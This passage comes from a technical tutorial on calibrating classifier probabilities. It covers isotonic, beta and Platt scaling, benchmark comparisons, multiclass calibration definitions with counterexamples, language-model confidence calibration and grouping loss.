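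*Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) averages the fits along this path, giving more weight to those that better balance accuracy and number of blocks. The method, ENIR, need not produce an increasing map. On the simulated data described earlier, ENIR had an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.35 for isotonic regression. On 40 real data sets, its root mean squared error was significantly lower than that of isotonic regression for two of three classifiers. However, those experiments used the classifiers' training data to fit the maps, so they provide little evidence about performance with a separate calibration set.

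*Non-Parametric Bayesian Isotonic Calibration* (Allikivi and Kull, 2019) found that both isotonic regression and ENIR tend to be overconfident. Label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range, improved both methods in more than 90% of the cases studied. But it makes already underconfident predictions even less confident, and it leaves the isotonic curve ragged.

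Their Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over piecewise linear, non-decreasing maps. It then uses random sampling to approximate the average map, weighting each map by its probability given the labels. This average is also non-decreasing, and it is smoother and less extreme than the single best-fitting map. In a simpler setting, with a uniform prior for one probability and five labels of 1, the Bayesian average is 6/7, while isotonic regression gives 1. On average, their method was better calibrated than isotonic regression and ENIR.

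### Flexibility and the number of labels

The table shows the average true ECE after correction, calculated for two classifiers whose true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8 in equally large groups. Temperature scaling has the right shape for the first classifier but not for the second.

| Calibration labels | Predictions 0.1 and 0.9: temperature | Predictions 0.1 and 0.9: isotonic | Predictions 0.3 and 0.9: temperature | Predictions 0.3 and 0.9: isotonic |
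|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |

For the first classifier, temperature scaling estimates one number from all the labels, while isotonic regression estimates two numbers, each from half of them. Temperature scaling's advantage would be larger if the predictions were continuous, because isotonic regression would then estimate values for many blocks. For the second classifier, more labels don't help temperature scaling much.

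Even a good map gives a probability that is too high about half the time. In *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024) simulated 100 true calibration curves between 0.9 and 1 and drew 500 calibration sets of 10,000 cases from each. At a randomly chosen prediction, logistic calibration was too high in 50% of the sets, beta calibration in 51% and isotonic regression in 55%. This matters when overestimating does much more harm than underestimating, as when a self-driving car estimates the probability that the road is clear. For such cases, Allikivi et al. recommend lower confidence bounds, one version of which was too high only 0.2% of the time.

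### Experiments on tabular data

Kull and colleagues compared calibration methods on 41 public data sets with seven classifiers, using five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. In each round, they trained the classifier on two-thirds of the training data and fitted the calibration map on the other third, then rotated the thirds and averaged the three calibrated classifiers. No method was significantly better than beta calibration for any classifier. Beta calibration was significantly better than isotonic regression on log loss for several classifiers, but the two were comparable on the Brier score. For one version of AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, the average log-loss ranks were 1.27 for beta calibration, 2.41 for logistic calibration, 3.12 for isotonic regression and 3.20 for no calibration. Isotonic regression usually ranked better on larger data sets.

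The logistic method in that comparison used the probabilities themselves rather than their log-odds. Some of beta calibration's advantage may therefore come from using logarithms, not from its third parameter.

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers on the 30 two-class data sets in TabArena, a collection of real tables with between 500 and 250,000 rows. The classifiers ranged from naive Bayes and logistic regression to tree ensembles such as CatBoost and pretrained neural networks such as TabICL and TabPFN. They ran five-fold cross-validation once on each data set. They set aside part of the training folds for calibration, keeping the class proportions the same, and measured results on the remaining fold. They don't give the size of the calibration sets, so the study can't show how many labels each method needs.

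The comparison covers four established methods and Pearsonify, a newer package that builds intervals around the predictions and turns them into probabilities. The table gives the average percentage change relative to the uncalibrated classifier.

| Method | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | smaller reduction than isotonic |
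| Isotonic regression | slight increase | −3.7% |
| Pearsonify | large increase | no improvement |

These averages include many runs in which calibration did not help. Beta calibration reduced the log loss in 67% of the runs, Venn-Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in 50%. Beta calibration reduced the Brier score in 57.5% of the runs, Venn-Abers in 54% and isotonic regression in 52.5%. Venn-Abers had fewer extreme failures than beta calibration, but raised the average prediction time by 140%.

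Calibration usually helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier, and usually harmed CatBoost. Of the four best uncalibrated classifiers by log loss, three (TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine) ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. The fourth, TabPFN, did better with beta calibration.

Part of the harm may come from smaller training sets rather than from the maps, because each calibrated classifier gave up some of its training cases to the calibration set. The AUC results suggest this, since beta calibration changed the average AUC by 0.06% and a strictly increasing map can't change AUC at all. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge the problem. They ran no significance tests, so the small gap between Venn-Abers and beta calibration doesn't establish which is better.

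*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by applying every map to the same saved predictions. The benchmark has nearly 2,000 combinations of data set and classifier, of which 1,159 have two classes. The main measure was the reduction in Brier score on test data, and methods were ranked by the average share of competing methods each one beat.

On older tabular classifiers, the best methods beat only about 60% of their competitors, while no calibration beat about 50%. On newer tabular classifiers, the three best methods beat more than 70%, while no calibration beat less than 50%. Calibration mattered most for image classifiers, where Platt scaling on the log-odds beat over 80% and no calibration beat less than 20%, but this group had only 13 experiments from three data sets.

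Across the three groups, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration did best. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling and is increasing over the whole range only when that term is zero. Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities made the older tabular classifiers worse on average. Centred isotonic regression did much better than ordinary isotonic regression, which suggests that the steps in the ordinary isotonic curve worsen its results.

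Venn-Abers barely improved on the uncorrected predictions for tabular data in *CalArena*, although it had the largest average gains in the study by Manokhin and Grønhaug. The two studies used different measures and classifiers. A few very poor classifiers can dominate an average percentage change in log loss, whereas a count of wins weights every experiment equally. Beta calibration did well in both studies, so it is the safest first choice for tabular data, but it still needs to beat the uncorrected predictions on new labels.

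### How the metric changes the ranking

*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports results in which isotonic regression wins on two measures and Platt scaling on a third.

| Measure | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.157 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Log loss | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.113 |
| Largest error in any bin | 0.358 | 0.456 | 0.476 |

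Predicted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 could explain the log-loss result. If software replaces a probability of 0 with 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid an infinite loss, one wrong prediction of 0 adds 34.5 to the total log loss but only 1 to the total squared error. One such mistake in about 3,700 cases would produce the whole gap of 0.009 between the two methods. The log loss of isotonic regression also varied almost three times as much as that of Platt scaling, as expected if rare, large losses were responsible.

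Like the earlier constant prediction of 0.5, a map that merges cases can have a low ECE but a poor Brier score. Berta and colleagues found that binning methods ranked very well on a 15-bin ECE but worsened the Brier score. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that a constant prediction had the best average rank of all 21 classifiers on a measure related to the ECE.

We should therefore compare maps by a proper scoring rule. The log loss is appropriate if confident mistakes are very harmful, and the Brier score if we don't want a few cases to determine the result.

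### Confidence in language-model answers

We can apply the same maps to a language model by setting Y = 1 if an answer is correct and using the model's confidence in the answer as p. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) did this in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of mathematical questions with over 2,000 test examples in total. One kind of confidence score averaged the probabilities the model gave to each token, or piece of text, in its answer. Another came from asking the model whether its answer was true.

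They fitted isotonic regression to every kind of score, Platt scaling to the true-or-false score and temperature scaling to scores based on the final answer alone. These corrections generally reduced the calibration error on questions from the same data set, and isotonic regression was often effective with only 50 labelled answers. If ten of those answers form a block, its observed frequency has a standard error of up to 0.16, so a correction fitted to so few answers can remove a large error but not a small one. Maps fitted to one model or data set often transferred badly to another, and transfer could work well in one direction but not in the other.

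A monotone map can't make an uninformative score informative. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Platt scaling had a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task, so it never changed how the answers ranked by confidence. A system that answers only its most confident 50% of questions would answer the same questions before and after scaling.

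When a model chooses from a list of options, temperature scaling can use the probabilities of all of them, so two answers with the same confidence can receive different corrections. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows this effect on questions with at least 11 options. The median confidence was 0.999 before temperature scaling, and afterward the middle 80% of confidences ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling used only the confidence in the chosen answer, so they had to apply the same correction to all answers with the same confidence.

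### Separate data for correcting and checking

Isotonic regression always has an ECE of 0 on the labels used to fit it, so those labels can't show whether the corrected classifier is calibrated.

Parametric maps cause a similar problem. Fitting Platt or beta calibration by log loss makes the average corrected prediction equal the observed frequency of class 1, because the fit adjusts the constant term until they match. The averaged PIT histogram on the labels used for fitting then has a mean of exactly ½, whether or not the corrected classifier is calibrated on new cases.

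The classifier's own training data aren't suitable for fitting the map either. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide explains that a classifier performs better on cases it has already seen, so a map fitted to them pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1. We therefore need three sets of labelled cases: one to train the classifier, one to fit the map and one to check the result. We can also use the second set to test the original classifier, but not the corrected one. If we use the third set to choose among several maps, its results again make the chosen map look better than it is, and we need a fourth set for a fair estimate.

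Cross-validation reduces the amount of training data lost by setting cases aside. We split the training data into parts, predict each part with a classifier trained on the others, and fit the map to those predictions. We still need labels not used in this process for the final check.

We should also split the data in a way that matches how we will use the classifier. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another language model's internal states. Here they had to identify one of 20 secret words. When fitted on a random half of the samples and tested on the other half, four kinds of map brought the ECE close to zero for almost every confidence score, including nearly uninformative ones. A map can do this by assigning every answer roughly the overall frequency of correct answers.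 Calibration was harder when the map was fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten, because some words are harder to identify than others. If we will use the oracle on new words, only the second split gives a fair estimate of its calibration error.

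## Classifiers with three or more classes

A mail filter with a third folder, for promotions, gives each message three probabilities, such as 0.5 for personal mail, 0.3 for a promotion and 0.2 for spam. A uniform PIT no longer guarantees that such predictions are calibrated. Calibration also has several definitions, and a classifier can satisfy some but not others.

### Why errors can cancel

We number the classes from 1 to K, and p = (p₁, …, p_K) now stands for the whole vector of predicted probabilities. We write q_y for the true frequency of class y among cases with the vector p. To compute Z, we put the classes in some order, divide the unit interval into pieces of lengths p₁ to p_K, and draw a point uniformly from the piece for the class that occurred. Given p, the density of Z on the piece for class y is q_y/p_y.

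With two classes, each prediction has its own step in the density of Z, so errors can't cancel. With K classes, a prediction can produce K − 1 steps, at p₁, p₁ + p₂ and so on, and steps from different predictions can fall at the same points and cancel.

The positions of the steps also depend on the order of the classes, which is natural for cold, mild and hot but arbitrary for personal mail, promotions and spam. Gneiting and Resin give an example in which Z is uniform when the classes are in one order but not when they are in another. The classifier in the example makes each of three predictions equally often, and the table gives the density of Z in each quarter of the unit interval.

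| Prediction | True frequencies | Density, order 1, 2, 3 | Density, order 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 1, 1, 0.4, 1.6 | 1, 1, 1.6, 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.4, 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 1.6, 1.6 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 1.6, 0.4, 1, 1 | 1.6, 1, 1, 0.4 |
| Average | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.8, 1.4, 0.8 |

In the first row, for example, class 2's piece runs from 0.5 to 0.75 and the class occurs 10% of the time, so the density there is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. With the classes in the order 1, 2, 3, the densities average exactly 1 in every quarter, even though all three predictions are wrong. If we swapped classes 2 and 3, about 350 of the values from 1,000 cases would fall in the third quarter instead of 250.

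The average prediction for each class also equals its overall frequency of 1/3. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured that a classifier with three or more classes could have both properties and still be miscalibrated, and this example proves their conjecture.

### What calibration can mean

Let ŷ be the predicted class, the one with the highest predicted probability, and let c be that probability, which we can call the confidence. Resin and colleagues compare these conditions:

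- Full calibration: P(Y = y | p) = p_y for every class y. Among cases with the same vector, every class has its predicted frequency.
- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = y | p_y) = p_y for every class y. We check each class separately and ignore how the remaining probability is divided.
- Confidence calibration: P(Y = ŷ | c) = c. Among cases with confidence 0.8, the predicted class is right 80% of the time.
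- Class-wise confidence calibration: P(Y = ŷ | ŷ, c) = c. This is the same condition, applied separately to each predicted class.
- Modal calibration: the class y with the highest P(Y = y | ŷ) is ŷ. When the classifier predicts spam, spam is the most frequent class.
- Marginal calibration: P(Y = y) = E[p_y] for every class y. Average predictions match overall frequencies.

If several classes tie for the highest probability, Resin and colleagues treat them as a set. For example, after a prediction of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), class 1 or class 2 should occur 80% of the time. Other papers have used "perfect calibration" for confidence calibration and "marginal calibration" for class-wise calibration, so it is safer to go by the formula than the name.

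Their paper introduces modal calibration. A classifier that always predicts class 1 with certainty, when class 1 occurs 70% of the time, has modal calibration but not confidence calibration. If a classifier always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), it has confidence calibration, because class 1 does occur 40% of the time, but it lacks modal calibration, because class 2 is more common.

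Class-wise calibration doesn't imply confidence calibration, even though it sounds stronger. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 40 cases in four groups of ten.

| Prediction | Cases in classes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.4 in the second and third groups and occurs in 8 of those 20 cases, as predicted. The other class probabilities also match their observed frequencies. But the confidence is 0.4 in the first and third groups, where the predicted class is right in only 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. For class 1, class-wise calibration pools the second and third groups, so their errors cancel, while confidence calibration pools the second group with the other predictions that have confidence 0.6. Modal calibration fails too, since class 2 is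 the most common class when the classifier predicts class 1.

### The hierarchy

Full calibration implies all the other conditions. Class-wise calibration implies marginal calibration, and class-wise confidence calibration implies confidence calibration. Resin and colleagues show with counterexamples that no other implications hold among these six.

They add three conditions based on the PIT: Z is uniform in every order of the classes, in at least one order, or on average over all orders. Full calibration implies the first, which implies the other two. Uniformity in one order doesn't imply uniformity on average. In Gneiting and Resin's example, the density of Z averaged over all six orders is 0.93 in the two outer quarters and 1.07 in the two inner ones.

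Another condition, threshold calibration, requires that wherever we cut the ordered classes into a lower and an upper group, the predicted probability of the lower group is calibrated. If this holds for every order of the classes, the classifier also has class-wise calibration, because we can put any class first and cut right after it. With three classes the converse also holds, because every cut separates one class from the other two.

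With four classes, a classifier can have class-wise calibration and still give miscalibrated probabilities for groups of classes. Resin and colleagues give an example of a classifier that always predicts 0.4 for one class and 0.2 for the other three. When it predicts (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), and when it predicts (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), they are (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). Over all its predictions, the classifier has both class-wise and confidence calibration. But these two predictions give classes 1 and 2 a combined probability of 0.6, and one or the other occurs only 50% of the time. Someone who acts on a group of classes, such as all the malignant diagnoses in a longer list, can't rely on class-wise calibration.

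### A transform that is uniform in every order

Checking every order would have exposed the problem in Gneiting and Resin's example, but that isn't always enough. In another example from Resin and colleagues, a classifier makes each of six predictions equally often.

| Prediction | True frequencies | Confidence | Predicted class is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (14/15, 1/30, 1/30) | 2/3 | 93% |
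| (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | 2/3 | 67% |
| (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | (0, 1/5, 4/5) | 2/3 | 80% |
| (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | (1/5, 8/15, 4/15) | 1/2 | 20% |
| (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | (4/15, 1/5, 8/15) | 1/2 | 20% |
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (4/15, 8/15, 1/5) | 1/2 | 20% |

We can check that Z is uniform by dividing the unit interval into sixths. In the order 1, 2, 3, the six predictions have densities of 1.4, 1, 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6 in the first sixth, which average 1. The densities also average 1 in the other five sixths and in the other orders.

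Yet the predictions with confidence 2/3 are right 80% of the time, and those with confidence 1/2 are right only 20% of the time. A single reliability diagram of confidence would reveal both errors. Modal calibration misses them because it pools all cases with the same predicted class. When the predicted probabilities are (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), class 2 is more than twice as common as class 1, but class 1 is still the most common class among all cases where the classifier predicts it.

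### Counting equations and unknowns

Such examples exist because a uniform Z imposes too few conditions. Suppose every predicted probability is a positive multiple of 1/n, and all possible vectors are equally common. There are

N = (n − 1)! / [(K − 1)! (n − K)!]

vectors. Each has K − 1 free true frequencies, since the last one follows from the others, so there are (K − 1)N unknowns.

The density of Z can change only at multiples of 1/n. Z is therefore uniform for a given order of the classes if P(Z ≤ i/n) = i/n for i = 1, …, n − 1, which gives n − 1 linear equations. Requiring this for all K! orders gives K!(n − 1) equations, and marginal calibration adds K more. The number of equations grows linearly with n, but the number of unknowns grows like n^(K−1).

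With three classes and n = 9, there are 56 unknowns and at most 51 equations. Full calibration, where every true frequency equals its prediction, always solves the equations. Because there are more unknowns than equations, there must be other solutions, and those close enough to full calibration have no negative frequencies. Each of these nearby solutions describes a miscalibrated classifier that passes the test in every order.

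With two classes, there are n − 1 possible predictions with one unknown each, and a single order gives n − 1 equations, so no unknowns are left over.

Many of the equations are redundant, so a few predictions can be enough. Gneiting and Resin's example has one free number, t. The true frequencies in its three rows are the predictions plus t times (0, 1, −1), (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), respectively. The classifier is calibrated at t = 0, and the example uses t = −0.15. At the limit, t = −0.25, class 2 occurs every time the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5 and never otherwise. Z is still uniform there when the classes are ordered 1, 2, 3.

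### The open conjectures

Resin and colleagues leave four implications as conjectures. Short calculations settle the two that concern Z directly. The first is that a uniform Z in every order implies marginal calibration, and the second is that class-wise calibration implies a uniform Z on average over all orders.

The first is true. Put any class y first. If it occurs, Z lies between 0 and p_y and averages p_y/2. If another class occurs, Z lies between p_y and 1. Reversing the order of the other classes reflects their pieces around the middle of that stretch, so over the two orders Z averages (1 + p_y)/2. The overall mean of Z for these two orders is therefore

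½ + ½(E[p_y] − P(Y = y)).

If Z is uniform in both orders, this mean is ½, so E[p_y] = P(Y = y).

The 40-case example disproves the second conjecture. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the density of Z is exactly 1 in four of the six orders. In the order 2, 1, 3 and its reverse, the four groups have densities of 4/3, 5/6, 3/4 and 7/6 in that interval, which average 49/48. The average over all six orders is then 145/144, so Z isn't uniform on average, although the classifier has class-wise calibration. The departure from uniformity is far too small to notice in practice. Resin and colleagues also list this example as class-wise calibrated without average uniformity.

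The other two conjectures involve a conditional version of the PIT check. For every level a and every class, it requires P(Z ≤ a) = a among the cases in which a falls in that class's piece. Resin and colleagues conjecture that if this condition holds in every order, threshold calibration does too, and that if the condition holds in at least one order, threshold calibration also holds in at least one order.

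### Correcting one class at a time

Isotonic regression needs predictions that we can sort from low to high, and vectors have no such order. The usual solution, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2002, is to treat each class separately. For class y, we label each case 1 if it belongs to class y and 0 otherwise, and fit an isotonic curve m_y to these labels as a function of p_y. The K corrected values rarely add up to 1, so we divide each of them by their sum:

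m_y(p_y) / [m₁(p₁) + … + m_K(p_K)].

The division can undo the calibration that the separate curves achieved. The table applies the method to Gneiting and Resin's example with unlimited data.

| Prediction | Separate isotonic values | After dividing by the sum | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.25) | (0.59, 0.12, 0.29) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.8, 0.25) | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
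| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.29, 0.12, 0.59) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |

The separate curves correct class 2 perfectly and leave classes 1 and 3 unchanged, whose probabilities already match the observed frequencies. Dividing by the sum then lowers class 2 from 0.8 to 0.62 and raises class 1 from 0.5 to 0.59. The squared error relative to the true frequencies is still 60% lower than for the original predictions, but no class is calibrated any more.

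*Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) traces the problem to an assumption that the frequency of class y depends only on p_y and not on the rest of the vector. Separate curves also need a lot of data. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 classes, each curve has only about ten positive cases.

They propose two alternatives that share data between classes. The first, NA-FIR, uses one non-decreasing function for all classes, chosen to minimize the log loss after the division. This problem is no longer convex, so PAV can't solve it, and they instead start from a PAV fit and improve it by random search. The second, SCIR, sorts the classes from most to least probable and estimates the chance that the true class is among the first r. For a prediction of (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), the running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The corrected probability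 of the third most likely class is the estimate for the first three minus the estimate for the first two. The corrected probabilities then add up to 1 without any division.

Arad and Rosset compared seven methods and the uncorrected predictions on 75 image and text classifiers. NA-FIR had the best average rank on log loss for five of the seven data sets. One-against-rest isotonic regression came last for every classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On a set of newsgroup messages with 20 classes, the same method had the best average rank on class-wise ECE but the worst on log loss, so choosing by class-wise ECE alone would have led to the wrong method.

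The new methods are slow. On ImageNet, NA-FIR took about 15 minutes and SCIR about two hours, while temperature scaling took seconds.

In the multiclass part of *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that one-against-rest binning methods made older tabular classifiers worse on average, while smooth one-against-rest methods did better. On data sets with three classes, a spline method that fits a smooth curve for each class beat structured matrix scaling more than half the time. Structured matrix scaling corrects all the log-probabilities together, using a matrix with penalties against overfitting. It overtook the spline method as the benchmark included data sets with more classes, and on image classifiers it beat nearly 95% of other methods.

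### Isotonic regression for the whole vector

Berta and colleagues extend the method to vectors in their earlier paper on isotonic regression and the ROC curve. Their algorithm divides the space of possible predictions into regions and assigns each region the class frequencies of the calibration cases that fall in it.

1. Start with one region that contains all possible predictions.
2. Choose a candidate point γ = (γ₁, …, γ_K) and divide the region into K parts. A prediction p goes to part k if p_k − γ_k is the largest of the K differences.
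3. Calculate the class frequencies in each part.
4. Reject the split if it violates a monotonicity condition.
5. Among the remaining candidates, choose the split that changes the frequencies most, weighting each part by its number of cases.
6. Repeat for the new regions until no permissible split is left.

With γ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), each prediction goes to the part for its most probable class. Raising γ₁ makes it harder for a prediction to enter part 1, much as raising a threshold does with two classes.

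The monotonicity condition generalizes the rule that an isotonic map never reverses the order of two predictions. If some γ divides the cases into K classes using the corrected vectors, then some γ must give the same division using the original vectors. With two classes, the algorithm gives ordinary isotonic regression.

In Gneiting and Resin's example, one split at the centre puts each of the three predictions in its own region. With unlimited data, the corrected vectors then equal the true frequencies, which they did not when each class was corrected separately.

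As with two classes, the calibration error on the calibration set is always zero, so it does not show whether the classifier is calibrated on new cases. Berta and colleagues therefore measured the log loss on test data, using logistic regression on the three and four most common classes of Covertype, a forest-type data set. They compared their algorithm with one that always splits regions at the centre and has no monotonicity condition. The simpler algorithm began to overfit as its regions became smaller. The monotone algorithm stopped splitting by itself at about the point where the test loss was lowest, and it needed fewer regions to reach a given loss.

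This evidence is limited because the experiments used one data set and the algorithm searched for γ on a grid instead of finding the best point exactly. The full monotonicity condition would have ruled out every split, so Berta and colleagues checked it only at the points they had used for splitting. They did not compare the method with temperature scaling or other parametric maps, and *CalArena* doesn't include it. For simplicity, they also restricted the method to a few classes. With more than about five, they consider calibration for every class too strict a requirement, and calibration for only the most probable classes a more natural one.

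Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026), in *Brenier Isotonic Regression*, define monotonicity differently. They require the corrected vector r(p) to be cyclically monotone, which means that for any list of predictions p¹, …, p^m, with p^(m+1) = p¹,

Σ r(pⁱ) · (pⁱ − pⁱ⁺¹) ≥ 0,

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. For two predictions, this means that the corrected vectors can't move in the opposite direction from the original ones. With two classes, it reduces to the usual rule that the map never decreases. Bao and colleagues fit such maps with optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost.

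### Choosing which checks to run

The stronger conditions take more work to check. The table counts the plots or comparisons that each one needs.

| Condition | What we need | 3 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Reliability diagrams | 1 | 1 |
| Class-wise | Reliability diagrams | 3 | 10 |
| Class-wise confidence | Reliability diagrams | 3 | 10 |
| Modal | Confusion matrices | 1 | 1 |
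| Marginal | Comparisons of two averages | 3 | 10 |
| Uniform Z in every order | PIT histograms | 3 | 1,814,400 |
| Full, with probabilities rounded to 0.1 | Groups of cases with the same vector | 66 | 92,378 |

A confusion matrix counts how often each class occurs for each predicted class. The PIT needs only half of the K! orders of the classes, because reversing an order doesn't affect uniformity. Ties for the highest probability can increase the number of diagrams for class-wise confidence calibration.

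Resin and colleagues suggest checking modal, marginal and confidence calibration together. This takes one confusion matrix, K comparisons of averages and one reliability diagram. They expect the combination to suit most applications, but say that nobody has yet implemented it or explored it in practice. We can try it on the examples above.

| Example | Modal | Marginal | Confidence | Class-wise | Uniform Z in every order |
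|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| 40 cases in four groups | fails | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Gneiting and Resin's three predictions | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Six predictions with confidence 1/2 or 2/3 | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Four classes, predictions of 0.4 and 0.2 | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |

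(The four-class example fails the modal check because a second class is as common as the predicted one.)

Each classifier fails at least one of the three suggested checks, but together the checks can still miss errors among the less likely classes. Suppose the mail filter predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) equally often, and the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) respectively. The filter swaps the probabilities of promotions and spam every time. It still passes all three checks, because personal mail is always the predicted class, is the most common class and occurs 60% of the time, and the other two classes each have an average predicted probability and an overall frequency of 0.2.

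For a more thorough assessment, Resin and colleagues suggest adding class-wise diagrams and PIT histograms for several randomly chosen orders of the classes. Another option is a reliability diagram for the two most likely classes together. The filter gives these two classes a combined probability of 0.9, but the true class is one of them only 70% of the time.

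## What calibrated probabilities can still get wrong

If a two-class classifier satisfies q(p) = p exactly, its calibration curve lies on the diagonal and its PIT is uniform. Its probabilities may still fail to distinguish one case from another, and they may be miscalibrated within particular subgroups or on a different population.

### A constant prediction

If 2% of card payments are fraudulent, a classifier that gives every payment a 2% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated. Its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal, and both levels of the density of Z, 0.98/0.98 and 0.02/0.02, equal 1. But its AUC is 0.5, and a bank that relies on it has to treat every payment the same way.

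Two additions to a calibration check expose a classifier that predicts the same probability for every case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend plotting the distribution of predicted probabilities separately for each outcome. If the prediction is constant, both plots show the same single spike. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, divide the classifier's log loss by the log loss of always predicting the overall class frequency. The ratio is 1 for that constant prediction and 0.72 for a calibrated classifier that predicts 0.2 and 0.8 equally often. A ratio above 1 means that the classifier does worse than the constant prediction.

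### Different true probabilities behind one prediction

The earlier classifier predicts 0.5 for every case, although half of the cases have a true probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. It is calibrated, but every prediction is wrong by 0.3.

To measure this error, let q(X) be the true probability given the features, and split the difference between prediction and label into three parts:

p − Y = [p − q(p)] + [q(p) − q(X)] + [q(X) − Y].

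When we square this and average, the cross terms vanish. The last part averages zero among cases with the same features, and the middle part averages zero among cases with the same prediction. The expected Brier score is therefore

E[(p − Y)²] = E[(p − q(p))²] + E[(q(p) − q(X))²] + E[q(X)(1 − q(X))].

The first term is the miscalibration. The second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same prediction, averaged over predictions. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if we know every true probability. In the example, the split is 0.25 = 0 + 0.09 + 0.16.

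We cannot determine the grouping loss from p and Y alone. Suppose that in a second population the classifier also predicts 0.5 for every case, and 0.5 is the true probability each time. In both populations the labels are independent and equal to 1 half the time, so samples of predictions and labels have the same distribution, as do all PIT histograms, isotonic curves and scores computed from them. Yet the grouping loss is 0.09 in the first population and 0 in the second. More generally, q(p) = p for a calibrated classifier, so the distribution of its predictions fixes the joint distribution of p and Y, and once we know it there is nothing more to learn from p and Y. Resin and colleagues accordingly describe this kind of calibration as the strongest definable from forecasts and outcomes alone.

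Predictions and labels give an upper limit on grouping loss. Among cases with prediction p, the variance of the true probabilities is at most q(p)(1 − q(p)), where q(p) is the event rate among those cases. This limit is 0.25 at a calibrated prediction of 0.5 but only about 0.02 at 0.98, so grouping loss must be small where calibrated predictions are near 0 or 1.

We need the features to estimate the grouping loss. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) group cases with similar predictions and use a decision tree to divide each group into regions of the feature space. If the observed frequencies are 0.6 and 0.8 in two equally large regions where the prediction is 0.7, the grouping loss there is at least 0.01. It could be larger, because the true probabilities can also vary within each region.

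Chance differences between regions inflate the estimate. With two regions of 50 cases each and a true probability of 0.5 throughout, it averages 0.0025 instead of 0. Grouping different predictions also inflates it, since a bin containing predictions of 0.6 and 0.8 has a variance of 0.01 even if every prediction equals the true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of each bias, and use separate data to choose the regions and to measure the frequencies in them.

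The method detected substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs when they were tested on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions, but little or none on ordinary photographs. Isotonic regression corrected the average confidence without removing the grouping loss. After this correction, one network, ConvNeXt, was still strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. Similarly, a language model that labelled questions by topic had detectable grouping loss on topics absent from its training but not on familiar ones. The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so failing to detect it on familiar data is weaker evidence than detecting it on unfamiliar data.

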